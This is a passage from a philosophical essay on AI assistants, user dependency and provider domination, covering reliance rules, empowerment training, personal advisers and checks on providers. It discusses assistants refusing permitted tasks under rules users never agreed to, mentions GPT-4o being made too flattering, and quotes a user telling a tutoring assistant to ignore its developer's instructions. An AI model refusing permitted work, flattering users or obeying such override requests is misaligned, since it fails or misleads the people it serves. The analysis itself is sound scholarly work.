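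OpenAI's next decisions reveal more about who was in control. GPT-4o, the model many users missed, was also the one OpenAI had made too flattering in April 2025. The company removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, restored it for paying customers within days of their protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests worked, so OpenAI was not free to ignore its users. But their influence fell short of control because it depended on OpenAI's willingness to listen, and they could not stop the company from removing the model again. They were in a similar position to Pettit's prisoner, who charms his jailer into unlocking the door.

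Users also try to preserve their companions themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who write instructions to restore a companion's old manner after an update, or who move it to another platform. Both can help, but instructions work only as far as the new model allows, and moving works only if another company offers a similar enough companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed how a companion should end, although updates and shutdowns have left users grieving as they would for a person.

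The Replika change also shows that a regulator can limit a provider's power and still leave a particular user no better protected against it. The company acted after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to children, so it was subject to legal control. But the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and nobody had consulted them.

Lange distinguishes his complaint from the republican one. He says a provider that had the same power but never encouraged users to treat its product as a friend would dominate them without committing the wrong he describes. The shop owner's case is close to this. She is not attached to her assistant, so she has Pettit's complaint against the provider and very little of Lange's. Lange extends his argument to assistants with long memories and, in a weaker form, to general assistants whose providers can foresee that people will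 treat them as companions and do nothing about it. Her assistant would come closer to these cases if it greeted her every morning as a partner in the business.

### Rules that users never agreed to

A provider also decides what its assistant will refuse to do. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an assistant that does the shopping but will not buy meat because its built-in rules forbid it. They ask whether the rules coerce the user, who never agreed to them and may think them mistaken.

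If an assistant's rules coerce its user, Steingrüber and Baum argue, the person or organisation that set the rules is coercing her, and the assistant is only the means. An abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting what she can do with her bank account, and nobody would blame the bank's software. But whether the rules coerce her depends on her alternatives. A supermarket that sells only vegan food does not coerce its customers if they can easily shop elsewhere. If an assistant that won't buy meat became the standard way of buying food, so that she could get meat only with great trouble, its rules might well coerce her.

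This makes coercion depend partly on how hard it is to stop using the assistant. An assistant might refuse to write the shop owner a harsh letter to a supplier who keeps failing to deliver. In her first month with the assistant, she would have written the letter herself. After two years of relying on it, she would write a worse letter or none. The rule behind the refusal now has more power over her, even though the provider has not changed it.

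Steingrüber and Baum argue that a provider can rarely defend its rules by proving them correct, because reasonable people disagree deeply about such matters. Some writers conclude that everyone affected should help to choose the rules. Steingrüber and Baum object that people would first have to agree on a fair way of choosing, and that the few rules everyone accepted might not be enough to govern an assistant. In their view, experts might do just as well, provided that users could always find another assistant with different rules.

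Steingrüber and Baum's case seems right for open refusals, where the user at least knows she needs to look elsewhere. It works less well for rules that shape advice without her knowledge, because she will not look for an alternative to advice that seems complete. Having several assistants to choose from also protects her only if they really differ, and Steingrüber and Baum themselves warn against assistants that are too similar.

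Whether a provider dominates its users depends on who can change the rules. The content of the rules matters to users, but it does not settle this question. A provider that could rewrite the rules tomorrow would have uncontrolled power even if users had unanimously approved every rule in force today. A rule that one user dislikes need not dominate her if she has a fair share of control over it.

### The wider arrangement

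Some philosophers think an account of domination should look beyond the provider. Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can effectively hold to account because regulation is too weak. Since everyone has these liberties, she concludes that all citizens of digital societies are dominated. She describes this domination as a relation between the AI system and the person subject to it, but traces it to social and economic structures that favour innovation over control.

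Maas is right that people can be subject to a system they never chose to use. A man who has never opened a chatbot may still need a bank or a benefits office to approve his application, and either might leave the decision to an algorithm. But calling the algorithm the dominator raises the earlier problem that most such systems have no will. It seems better to say that he is under the power of the officials or managers who use it. And if everyone is dominated, calling people dominated does little to distinguish the shop owner from a neighbour who uses the same assistant once a month.

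Hamilton finds domination in individual lives and in politics, though his examples come mainly from advertising and social media. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted adverts won't spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The comparison is far-fetched, because the precaution takes almost no effort.

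The political examples are more serious. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya minority, and the company had to decide whether to allow it. OpenAI blocked a man who had used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that was standing for mayor. Each decision affected a whole political community, which had no way to hold the company to account.

Hamilton gives two replies to the common objection that people who dislike a platform can leave it. The first is that avoiding data collection would mean giving up much of the internet, including the parts people need for work. The second is that people who leave must still live under the politicians whom the remaining users elect. The second reply is more interesting because it concerns people whom leaving could not protect, however easy it was.

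Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, begins with a very visible individual, Elon Musk. After buying Twitter in 2022, Musk dismissed its board, restored banned accounts and briefly suspended journalists. He also held polls, including one on whether he should step down as head of the company. Most of the more than 17 million votes were in favour, and he later gave up the post of chief executive but kept the company. Users had a say when the owner chose to give them one, as with GPT-4o.

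Yet Hoeksema thinks that focusing on owners leaves out much of what gives a platform its power. If Musk sold Twitter, now X, the next owner would inherit most of his power. A platform becomes more valuable to each user as others join, so the largest tends to keep growing, and investors will wait years for a profit while it does. Public bodies come to rely on it too. During the pandemic, for example, many European governments built contact-tracing apps on systems supplied by Google and Apple.

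Hoeksema also takes up the objection that digital domination is too trivial to matter. The philosopher Christopher McCammon proposed that power dominates only when refusing to cooperate would leave a person much worse off than cooperating. In Hoeksema's examples, a shop assistant who refuses to sell you sweets has no such power over you, but a drug dealer may have it over an addict. By this test, the provider did not dominate the shop owner in the first month but has since come somewhat closer to doing so.

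Hoeksema doubts that McCammon's test gives a clear boundary, and prefers an idea from the philosophers Tom O'Shea and Seth Lazar. They point out that many small powers can add up to serious domination, even if none of them is worth contesting alone. A single letter or slightly slanted recommendation would not justify a dispute with the provider, and a person might put up with hundreds of them over two years without ever finding the right moment to object.

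### Whether structures dominate or help others to

Republican theorists disagree about whether an arrangement such as a market can itself dominate people. Lovett thinks it cannot. He imagines an island where a few masters own many slaves, until all the masters repent and sail away. The former slaves may be hungry and badly housed, but nobody is left who could interfere with them, so they are no longer dominated.

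Alex Gourevitch, who studies the nineteenth-century American labour movement, takes the other side. A worker of that time could leave a cruel employer, but he then had to find another, because a small class owned nearly all the workshops and land. Gourevitch calls this structural domination, and says that such workers assented to their jobs without truly consenting. Gädeke similarly holds that domination rests on laws and customs that give some people a lower standing.

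Hoeksema declines to choose between the two sides, arguing that structures need changing whether they dominate people or only help others dominate them. That is sensible up to a point, but Lovett's island shows what each side gets right. If the island's law still treats the former slaves as property, the next ship could bring new masters. Lovett is right that nobody dominates the former slaves until a ship brings new masters. But they have an urgent reason to repeal the law before that happens, and someone who thought only about the old masters would miss it.

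A market resembles that law. It can leave a person with few options, but it does not decide to, and it cannot take offence at her criticism or see an advantage in charging her more. It therefore does not dominate her on Pettit's definition, but it can determine how many companies are able to dominate her and how easily they can do so.

### Which of them the shop owner should complain about

The shop owner's complaint is mainly against the provider.

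| | Does it have a will? | Can it interfere with her? | What checks it? | What would help if it were the dominator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Probably not in the relevant sense | Yes, through its advice | The provider can retrain it or switch it off, but she cannot | Keeping it weak enough to correct, or not building it |
| The provider | Yes, through its managers | Yes, through the price, the terms and the assistant's behaviour | Publicity, competition and some laws, few of which she can use herself | Enforceable limits on what it may change, and a cheap way to leave |
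| The market and the law | No | They narrow her options without choosing to | Legislators could change them | New rules for every provider |

Identifying which party dominates matters because a remedy aimed at the wrong one can fail or even do harm. Making the machine more obedient to the people who run it is the natural response if the machine is the danger, and might be wise with a superintelligence. But an assistant that always follows its provider's instructions gives the provider more complete power over the user, because nothing stands between the provider's decisions and the advice she receives. Sparrow's argument is a reason to keep machines under human control, but it leaves open which humans should have that control. Giving the assistant better values would not resolve this either if the provider could replace them in the next update.

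Binding one company might not be enough if her circumstances changed. Suppose all her suppliers began to accept orders only through AI assistants, and four companies offered such assistants on much the same terms. No single company could demand much from her, because she could switch in an afternoon, but she would have to use one of the four. If they agreed to raise prices, they would dominate her together. Even without an agreement, she would be in the position of Gourevitch's worker. A better contract with one company would do little about that. She would need rules that bound all four, or a way to reach her suppliers without an assistant.

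## Designing how a system helps

A provider could reduce dependency without changing its contracts, because it decides how its assistant helps. The assistant that writes the shop owner's letters could ask what she wants to say before drafting, or occasionally suggest that she write one herself. But she didn't ask to be taught, and she might find this annoying.

### What the companies' rules ask for

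Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on user reliance. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to foster reliance on itself beyond what a person "would endorse on reflection". They want Claude to help differently if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for her. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

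OpenAI's rule is firmer but narrower. The *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of the company's rules for how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to form any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". Neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch this rule off. Under the same heading, OpenAI wants the assistant to help people find their own way through life without making their decisions for them. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with a man they are no longer sure about. OpenAI approves of an answer that asks when things began to change, and disapproves of one that tells the user to move on. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the changes include more detail on how assistants should relate to teenagers.

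The shop owner's letters seem to fall outside OpenAI's rule, because they don't replace anyone's company and she has already decided to send them. Her question about the lease comes closer to falling under it. Anthropic's rule covers both, but how it applies depends on what she is asked to reflect on. She would surely endorse having any one letter written for her, but she might not endorse being unable to write one in two years' time. An assistant that deals with one request at a time will usually be guessing only whether she would endorse help with that request.

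Both companies also warn against the opposite fault. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to lecture people, or to ask more clarifying questions than a simple task needs, and they say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. OpenAI prefers defaults to fixed rules where it can, partly to avoid paternalism.

Businesses that build on a model can decide whether it coaches users. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the assistant to give a pupil hints in algebra and never the full solution. If the pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the assistant should keep giving hints, because the developer's instructions outrank the user's. This ranking would suit a college that wants its apprentices to learn, but it would also let a business that profits from helpless customers tell the assistant never to coach anyone. OpenAI trusts that developers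 who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That is reasonable when users dislike the restriction, but competition offers less protection when they are happy and becoming dependent.

### Whether assistants follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its rules. Some of the gap is deliberate, since OpenAI usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of what its models do. The rest comes from training that accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, or teaches good behaviour that doesn't carry over to new cases. In March 2026 the company released a set of test prompts covering every part of the rules that concerns text. OpenAI calls the result a "low-resolution view" because the set has few prompts relative to the number of rules.

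*SpecEval* (2025) reports an external audit of 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts and other models as judges. The main analysis tested whether each company's models followed that company's rules, as judged by its own model, and found consistent discrepancies. Using a company's own model as the judge makes it harder for the company to complain that an outsider misread the rules, although the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is grading. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, separates evidence about how models behave from evidence about what developers do to make them behave that way, and finds significant gaps in both.

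Like the providers' safety tests, these tests evaluate replies, so they would reveal little about dependency. A provider could better test Anthropic's rule by showing willing customers a summary of what they had handed over to the assistant during the past year and asking whether they were glad they had. The assistant would have changed some customers' minds, as Carroll and colleagues' examples suggest, but their answers would still be more informative than a grader's guess.

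Few researchers seem to be working on such tests. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. Deskilling and addiction received much less attention than hate speech, dangerous content or factual errors. They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten concerned effects on people's thinking or mental health, and none concerned deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but it would have to miss a great many for these topics to be well studied.

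Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect. Regulators don't require companies to deal with these effects, and companies don't profit from doing so. The effects are also hard to identify, and academics tend to study whatever the industry is studying. Emotional reliance has received more attention than lost skill. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, clinicians helped OpenAI define unhealthy attachment and decide how ChatGPT should respond to it. Nobody seems to have done similar work on the loss of skills such as writing business letters.

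### Training an assistant to keep options open

Rules about reliance require an assistant to judge what is good for a person. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by training assistants to increase how much people can do, whatever they turn out to want. They call the quantity "empowerment", and define it as the most information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S), over all the ways she might choose her actions

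Here A is what she does, S is the state of the world afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them. Mutual information is roughly how much someone who saw only the outcome would learn about what she did. If the outcome would be the same whatever she did, they would learn nothing, and her empowerment is zero.

Suppose the shop owner has to decide whether to renew the lease, whether to change wholesaler, and whether to open on Sundays. These three decisions allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. If she can reliably bring about any of them, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, one for each yes-or-no decision. If the landlord will instead decide on the lease by tossing a coin, she has only 2 bits. If she makes all three decisions but each has the opposite result one time in ten, each is worth about 0.53 bits and the total is about 1.6. The measure therefore depends on how reliable her options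 are as well as how many she has.

Du and colleagues (2020) used this idea to train an assistant in *AvE*. Earlier assistants had mostly tried to infer a person's goal and then help with it, which works badly when the guess is wrong. Du and colleagues instead rewarded their assistant for increasing the person's control over her surroundings. Calculating that control exactly was too slow for real-time use, so they devised a faster proxy and tested it with people trying to land a simulated spacecraft.

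*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to write the parts of a program that were easy to predict from what the programmer had already written, and to stop where the text became hard to predict. The reasoning is that predictable text involves little choice, while the programmer probably has a decision to make where the text is unpredictable. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, even though it made fewer suggestions.

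An assistant trained this way might fill in the shop owner's order numbers and dates, then stop before the sentence in which she forgives the supplier or threatens to leave. That seems a good division of labour because she would still make the decisions, though she might not write the sentences. The study didn't test whether the programmers could still write the predictable parts themselves.

Increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. Suppose the shop owner and her neighbour share a delivery van with eight slots a week. If each can choose from four slots, each has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. An assistant that maximised only the shop owner's options could reserve all eight for her, so that she could pick one at the last minute. She would then have 3 bits and her neighbour none.

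In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found the same effect in simulations. They put assistants in small grid worlds with more than one person and trained each assistant to increase one person's empowerment. In some of these worlds, the other people lost a good deal of influence over their surroundings and did worse at their own tasks. Training the assistant to increase everyone's joint empowerment reduced the problem, but the person it was meant to help then did less well. This matters for any assistant that acts in a market, where reserving stock for one customer can leave none for another.

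### What a count of options leaves out

Empowerment counts options regardless of whether they matter. A choice among eight typefaces for a letterhead counts as 3 bits, the same as the shop owner's decisions about her lease, her wholesaler and Sunday opening. A designer can restrict the calculation to outcomes that people care about, but then somebody has to decide which ones those are, and the measure was attractive because it avoided that judgement.

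The measure can miss dependency if the calculation includes the assistant. Suppose that when the shop owner signed up, she could reliably bring about four outcomes by herself and eight with help. After two years she can manage only two by herself, but still eight with help. Her empowerment has stayed at 3 bits with the assistant running but fallen from 2 bits to 1 without it. An assistant trained on the first figure would have no reason to avoid this loss, while training on the second, or on a mixture of the two, would give it a reason to keep her in practice. That would be an improvement on training for approval, but the provider would have to test her or make assumptions about her to work out what she can do alone.

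Domination is harder to fit into this measure. A slave with eight options and a kindly master who is certain never to interfere has 3 bits, the same as a free person with those options. If the master instead blocks the slave's choice at random one time in a hundred, the figure falls only to 3 × 0.99 = 2.97. The measure therefore counts a master's power only to the extent that he is likely to use it, much as Carter and Kramer do.

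The calculation would be more republican if it assumed that the master will interfere as much as he can. The slave's empowerment would then be zero, because the master could block everything. The shop owner's empowerment would depend on what could stop her provider from interfering, and an assistant trained to increase her empowerment can't do much about that.

### An adviser that reasons with the user

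If it is hard to know what a person would want on reflection, an assistant could help her reflect. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, the philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025; not the Lange who wrote about companions) proposes an adviser that would learn about a user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of her behaviour. It would build one model of the person she is and another of the person she wants to be, then give advice that should help her become more like the person she wants to be.

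Lang prefers this to an adviser with a built-in creed, such as a utilitarian or a Calvinist one. People are unlikely to choose such an adviser unless they already share its creed, and it would keep defending that creed to someone who had outgrown it. Generic principles are also of limited use for choices such as how to care for a dying parent, where much depends on the particular person and her history.

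But people's ideas of who they want to be also change. Suppose a user has told the adviser that she wants to be a vegetarian. A host offers her a meat dish, the adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that being a vegetarian isn't who she is. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may be making excuses because the food smells good. If the adviser holds her to what she first said, it may stop her from changing, but if it accepts whatever she says now, it will indulge every lapse. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

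The first two explanations are fairly easy to tell apart, since a person who was misunderstood will say she never held the value, and one who has changed will say she no longer holds it. The excuse is harder to spot because it can sound like either. Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between two kinds of conflict. In the first, a person can value both options without contradiction, as when someone with one day in a town has to choose between a hike and a concert. In the second, a person is drawn to something that should not count at all from the point of view she endorses, as the lapsed vegetarian is drawn to the pleasure of eating meat. Lang suggests that the adviser should look for excuses only in the second kind of conflict, and should side with the view the person endorses unless she can give reasons for dropping it.

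Lang calls the method "co-reasoning" and places it between paternalism and docility. The adviser asks the user what has changed and why, and must be able to explain its own doubts. It expects a fuller explanation when a change is large, sudden and poorly motivated than when it is small and easy to understand. It doesn't veto anything, but it won't revise its picture of the user without some discussion, which Lang describes as "constructive friction".

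If the shop owner had told such an adviser at the beginning that she wanted to run the business herself, it could have reminded her when she asked it to decide about the lease. Her present assistant does not do that. But Lang's standard of proof seems better suited to sudden changes than to hers. She gave up control of the shop in small, well-motivated steps, and under that standard the adviser should question such steps least. Lang recognises that values can drift unnoticed, and an adviser might catch the drift by comparing her present conduct with what she said two years earlier. It would have to do this on a schedule, because no single request would prompt the comparison.

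### Queloz's objection and Lang's reply

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Matthieu Queloz (2025) criticises the proposal from the standpoint of the "liberalism of fear". This is the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that a liberal society should try to prevent the worst evils before it pursues the greatest goods. For Queloz, the worst evil here is that someone powerful could manipulate people through their personal advisers.

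Queloz also doubts that the adviser and the user can reason as equals, because the adviser has superhuman recall, even though both may be bound by the same rules of discussion. He imagines the adviser telling a user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her current feeling is an outlier, in a passage that Lang (2026) quotes in reply in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*. The adviser might be wrong, but the user would find it hard to argue.

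A further objection is that personal advice can turn shared problems into private ones. If the provider doubled its fee, for example, an adviser might help the shop owner to budget more carefully or to worry less. That might be good for her, but the provider could still double its fee whenever it liked. Queloz thinks personalisation could make domination more stable by presenting injustices as challenges for self-improvement.

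He proposes three political constraints on such advisers. Preventing domination should take priority over helping people fulfil their aspirations. The public should be able to contest the norms an adviser operates by. And designers should recognise that some civic burdens can't be personalised, which presumably means an adviser should not tailor a citizen's duties to suit her private aims.

Lang answers that an adviser built to his design would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could influence it only through the basic commitments it needs in order to work at all, such as rules of logic and a theory of how values change. He accepts that designers may need to disclose some of these. As for the 132 occasions, he thinks strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives all told you that your present mood was out of character, or your own diary showed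 that it was, you would be right to take it seriously. And whether an adviser makes its user less political depends on the user, since a person with political aims could use it to pursue them.

Lang accepts that non-domination should come first. He also accepts that the public should be able to contest the norms, though he has reservations about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. He rejects the third constraint, because an adviser that pressed a set of civic beliefs on its user would no longer be personal.

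Lang is right that evidence doesn't become suspect just because there is a lot of it. But the comparison with friends and diaries leaves out who holds the evidence. The shop owner can reread her diary, and thirty friends can disagree with one another. When the adviser counts 132 occasions, it has decided which conversations to include and what they meant. Much of the worry would go away if the shop owner could look up the conversations herself and ask another adviser to read them.

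In his reply on domination, Lang says that ensuring companies follow his design is a separate matter, and hard to verify. This concedes more than he seems to notice, because for Queloz, as for Pettit, whether they do is the main point. An adviser that responds only to its user protects her only as long as the company keeps it that way. Lang's design would rule out interference by others much more convincingly if it ran on the user's own computer.

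### Advisers on moral questions

Some of the shop owner's questions are moral. For example, her supplier of twenty years may be delivering late because his wife is ill, and she has to decide how patient to be. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue that an assistant should not simply tell her the answer, because people can learn from others in two different ways.

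Suppose Sonja is wondering whether to go for a walk, and Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell her, and she can take his word for it, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. She forms the same belief either way, but it depends on Rahij being trustworthy only if she takes his word. Landes and colleagues call taking someone's word "deference" and being prompted to see something for oneself "inspiration". Even a person who doesn't understand the subject can inspire. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja got the statistics wrong in her new paper, and the joke makes her think back and find a real mistake.

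Deference lets people know things they could never check, such as who the last emperor of Byzantium was. Landes and colleagues think it has a particular drawback in moral matters, because a person becomes morally better only if her motives improve, and obeying good advice can leave them unchanged. If she then lost her adviser, she would be no better at deciding than before, and perhaps worse from lack of practice. They accept that someone who loses the ability to read a map may gain a more useful skill, but they deny that any other skill could make up for losing moral judgement, which they regard as valuable in itself and part of being human.

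They therefore favour a Socratic adviser, which questions people and leaves the conclusion to them. With the late supplier, it might ask the shop owner what she would expect of him if she were the one with a sick husband. This also gives her some protection against slanted advice, because she can weigh the reasons herself without having to trust the adviser. But Lang doubts that a Socratic system could be free of values of its own, since something has to determine which questions it asks. An adviser that asked only about the supplier's troubles and never about her overdraft would steer her without recommending anything.

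The argument also applies to less of her work than it might seem. A letter about a missing pallet is more like a map than a moral dilemma, and a person would soon stop using an assistant that asked Socratic questions about every such letter. Landes and colleagues give an assistant good reason to hold back on the sick man's deliveries, but hardly any to do so on the pallet.

### Coaching, friction and limits

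Designers can hold back help in more ordinary ways, such as having the system coach users, adding friction like a question or a short delay, or limiting how much anyone uses it. Chalkidis and Søgaard recommend feedback that exercises users' memory, attention and critical thinking, along with design that encourages people to disengage. They also expect information campaigns and regulation to be necessary.

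Critics can object that this is paternalistic. The shop owner is an adult who asked for a letter. Coaching her would take some of her evening and give her a worse letter, and in the earlier numerical model she would often be better off without the coaching. An assistant has time to explain, unlike someone whose friend is stepping onto the wrong train, so it can hardly justify coaching her against her wishes. It could just tell her that she hasn't written a letter herself for four months and ask whether she minds.

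Yet an assistant needs a default for when nobody has told it how to help, and that default will affect what people do. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) discusses this problem through the "nudge", a way of presenting choices that changes what people do without removing any option. An employer who wants staff to save for retirement can enrol them unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make everyone choose before continuing. The first two each favour one result. The third takes up everybody's time, and its wording may still favour one answer.

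The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes that nudges are unavoidable. Koralus thinks he overstates this. Many ways of wording a choice make no difference, some effects shrink as people gain experience, and one reanalysis found no evidence that nudges work once it corrected for the tendency to publish only positive results. Still, he accepts that some choices need a default, because people don't have the attention to consider every one. He worries more about scale. An employer's form affects one decision, while an assistant that frames most of a person's decisions could run her life by what he calls "autocomplete". Refusing such help doesn't solve this, because someone without it may be unable to keep up. Koralus therefore also wants assistants to ask people questions, as long as they keep the complexity manageable.

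The shop owner's assistant could write letters unless she asked for coaching, coach her unless she asked for letters, or ask her which she wanted. Asking is the most respectful option if it happens rarely, but if the assistant asked every time, she would click through without reading. OpenAI similarly notes that when an assistant that carries out tasks makes people confirm trivial actions, they may get into the habit of confirming everything. Asking her when she signs up, and again every six months with a note of what she has stopped doing herself, would probably achieve more than a daily reminder.

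Pettit's story about the key to the alcohol cupboard suggests that the user should be the one to set a strict limit, such as ten letters a week. A student who chats until four every morning might be glad to set a midnight limit that he could lift only with a day's notice. If the provider set the same limit for his own good, it would be using power over him that he had not given it, and it might be tempted to sell him an exemption.

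Limits and friction do the most damage to people who need assistance for access. Coaching is pointless for a blind man who uses an assistant to read his post, and a quota would leave him with unread letters. A woman with severe dyslexia might need every letter written for her. Letting anyone turn the friction off without giving a reason would be better than exempting disabled users, who would have to disclose a disability to a company and hope that it believed them. Some people who would have benefited from the friction will turn it off too, but that seems more acceptable than others losing access to their own post.

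| | The shop owner, who only wants the letter | An apprentice who wants to learn | The blind man, who needs his post read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching that the user can't turn off | Costs her time and gives her worse letters | Suits him | Useless to him |
| Finished work, with an occasional question about what she wants | Suits her, and warns her that she is losing practice | Works if he asks for coaching | Harmless if he can turn the question off |
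| A limit set by the provider | Sends her back to writing, whether she likes it or not | Doesn't teach him anything by itself | Cuts him off |
| A limit set by the user | Useful if she has decided to stay in practice | Useful before an exam | He need not set one |

For the shop owner, the second arrangement looks best. The assistant would keep writing her letters, but for the lease, it would set out the considerations and ask what sort of shop she wanted to run before recommending anything. This would take her a few minutes a year, and she could refuse it. But the arrangement would also depend on the provider, which could remove the question in the next update if too many customers started writing their own letters.

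## Checks on the provider

Suppose the shop owner's provider publicly pledges never to raise her fee faster than inflation, take a wholesaler's money for a recommendation, or close an account without giving a reason, and its managers mean it. Republicans would still say that the company dominates her, because it can withdraw the pledge without asking anyone.

### Why a promise of self-restraint is not enough

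According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett's early work denied that self-regulation by the powerful reduces domination at all. People still objected to slavery when a slaveholder promised to be gentle, because they wanted him to lose his power.

The same reasoning applies to good behaviour that a provider builds into its assistant, because the next update could remove it. The provider's rules on reliance affect the help a user gets today, which matters a good deal, but they don't limit what the provider may do next year.

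Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, distinguish how capable an AI agent is from whom it serves. They use "agentiality" for the degree to which a system is really authorised to act as the user's own agent. In their view, a system aligned by a company that owes the user no duty of loyalty has little more than the appearance of agentiality. Similarly, a house buyer needs her own solicitor even if the seller's is skilled and honest.

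A natural objection is that the pledge does seem to change something if the provider would lose customers and have to pay compensation for breaking it.

The objection is right about some promises, but the cost of breaking a promise must be large enough to deter the provider, and dependency keeps raising the amount needed. Suppose 10,000 customers are in the shop owner's position, and breaking the pledge would cost the provider £10 million. In the first month, each customer would pay at most £40 a month more before leaving, so the provider could gain about £4.8 million a year by breaking the pledge. After two years, each would pay up to £200 a month more, so the possible gain rises to £24 million a year and the same £10 million cost no longer deters the provider.

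It also matters who can penalise the provider. Customers can punish a price rise because they see it on their bills, but they can't punish a secret arrangement with a wholesaler. When a pledge is in a contract that a court will enforce, the provider no longer decides whether it faces a penalty for breaking the pledge. Republicans can accept that such a pledge reduces domination, since the restraint comes partly from outside the provider.

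### Maas's proposal to design for non-domination

*Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, describes three ways the people who build and run AI systems come to dominate the people those systems affect. Maas mainly discusses systems in hospitals, courts and benefits offices, but most of the argument also applies to assistants.

The first is decision-making power. Someone who wants a loan cannot approve her own application, so she depends on the bank. If the bank uses an algorithm, she also depends on the developers who chose its data and decided how to weigh it. How much they dominate her varies with whether she can try another bank, whether she needs the money for a house or only wants spare cash, and whether anyone is accountable for the result.

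Technical limits also make the provider hard to check. Developers often cannot explain why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer, and because the system learned its behaviour from data, it may be unclear who is responsible. A bank's system might reject everyone from one postcode because the bank refused most earlier applicants from there, and an applicant can hardly challenge a reason that nobody can state. If the shop owner's assistant began to favour one wholesaler, the provider might not know whether training had biased the assistant or the wholesaler had improved.

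The third is the set of social structures that strengthen developers and weaken everyone else. In particular, companies are generally allowed to release a new technology until someone proves it is harmful. Harm is hard to prove while the effects are still unknown, and laws tend to be passed after the product is released.

Maas proposes making non-domination an explicit aim of design. Developers would involve the people affected by their system in each project. The law would also have to require this involvement, because developers could otherwise stop offering it. Openness alone is not enough, since a dictator who announces every decree in advance still dominates the people subject to it.

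Maas calls the missing element "participation teeth". The law would place an independent person, trained for the job, in the design process to advise developers on whom to consult and check that they took the answers seriously. Developers would publish what they heard and what they did about it, and the people consulted could object.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that participation takes a lot of time and money and may lead to worse decisions. Maas replies that it is worth these drawbacks because people cannot opt out of systems that run through courts, banks and hospitals. This is a good reply for those systems, but a weaker one for a shopkeeper's AI assistant, which she was free to refuse at the start. Consultation during design also suits systems that rarely change. A provider that releases several major updates a year would have to consult people almost continuously, or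 their input would apply to a version it soon replaced.

The shop owner therefore also needs protection that works after release. She could have an easy way to leave, warning of changes, a way to get decisions reversed, or rules that someone other than the provider enforces.

### A cheap way to leave

If she can leave cheaply, she doesn't have to persuade the provider. In the earlier example, a rival's assistant was worth £20 a month less to her than her present one. Suppose she would also need thirty hours, at £20 an hour, to teach it about her suppliers, her prices and how she likes to write. That comes to £600, or £50 a month over the first year, which brings her exit cost to £70 a month. If she could take her records and the assistant's memory with her, in a form the rival could read, she might need only two hours. Her exit cost would then fall to about £23 a month, and so would the largest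 price increase the provider could impose before she left.

Part of this right already exists. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. Guidance from European regulators excludes what the company has inferred from those data. She could take her old letters, but perhaps not the assistant's inference that she dislikes confrontation and wants her complaints softened, and that inference may be what made the assistant so convenient.

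Reisman and Whitt go further than copying data and propose shared technical standards that would let AI systems from different makers work together. A person could then choose an agent that served her, send it to deal with a company's systems, and replace it without giving up everything connected to it. They expect businesses to resist, because a company earns more from an agent that serves the company.

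The downloaded model described earlier would protect her most, but she would have to maintain it herself, and nobody would be obliged to fix its faults.

None of this would restore her skill, and being able to leave easily doesn't protect her from slanted advice that she believes is honest.

### Notice and continuity

A provider could promise, in a contract the customer can enforce, to give ninety days' notice of any important change and to keep the old version running in the meantime. The customer could then send the same request to both versions and compare the answers. For changes that no single customer could detect, the provider could run a fixed set of requests through both versions and publish the results, including how often each one recommended wholesalers that pay for advertising.

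How useful ninety days' notice is depends on how often she can practise. In the earlier numerical model, seven coached letters would restore the skill she lost over ten that the assistant finished for her. If she writes a difficult letter every week, she could be ready in two months. But she plans her Christmas stock only once a year, so ninety days might not give her even one chance to practise. For work like that, she would need a longer notice period or another assistant.

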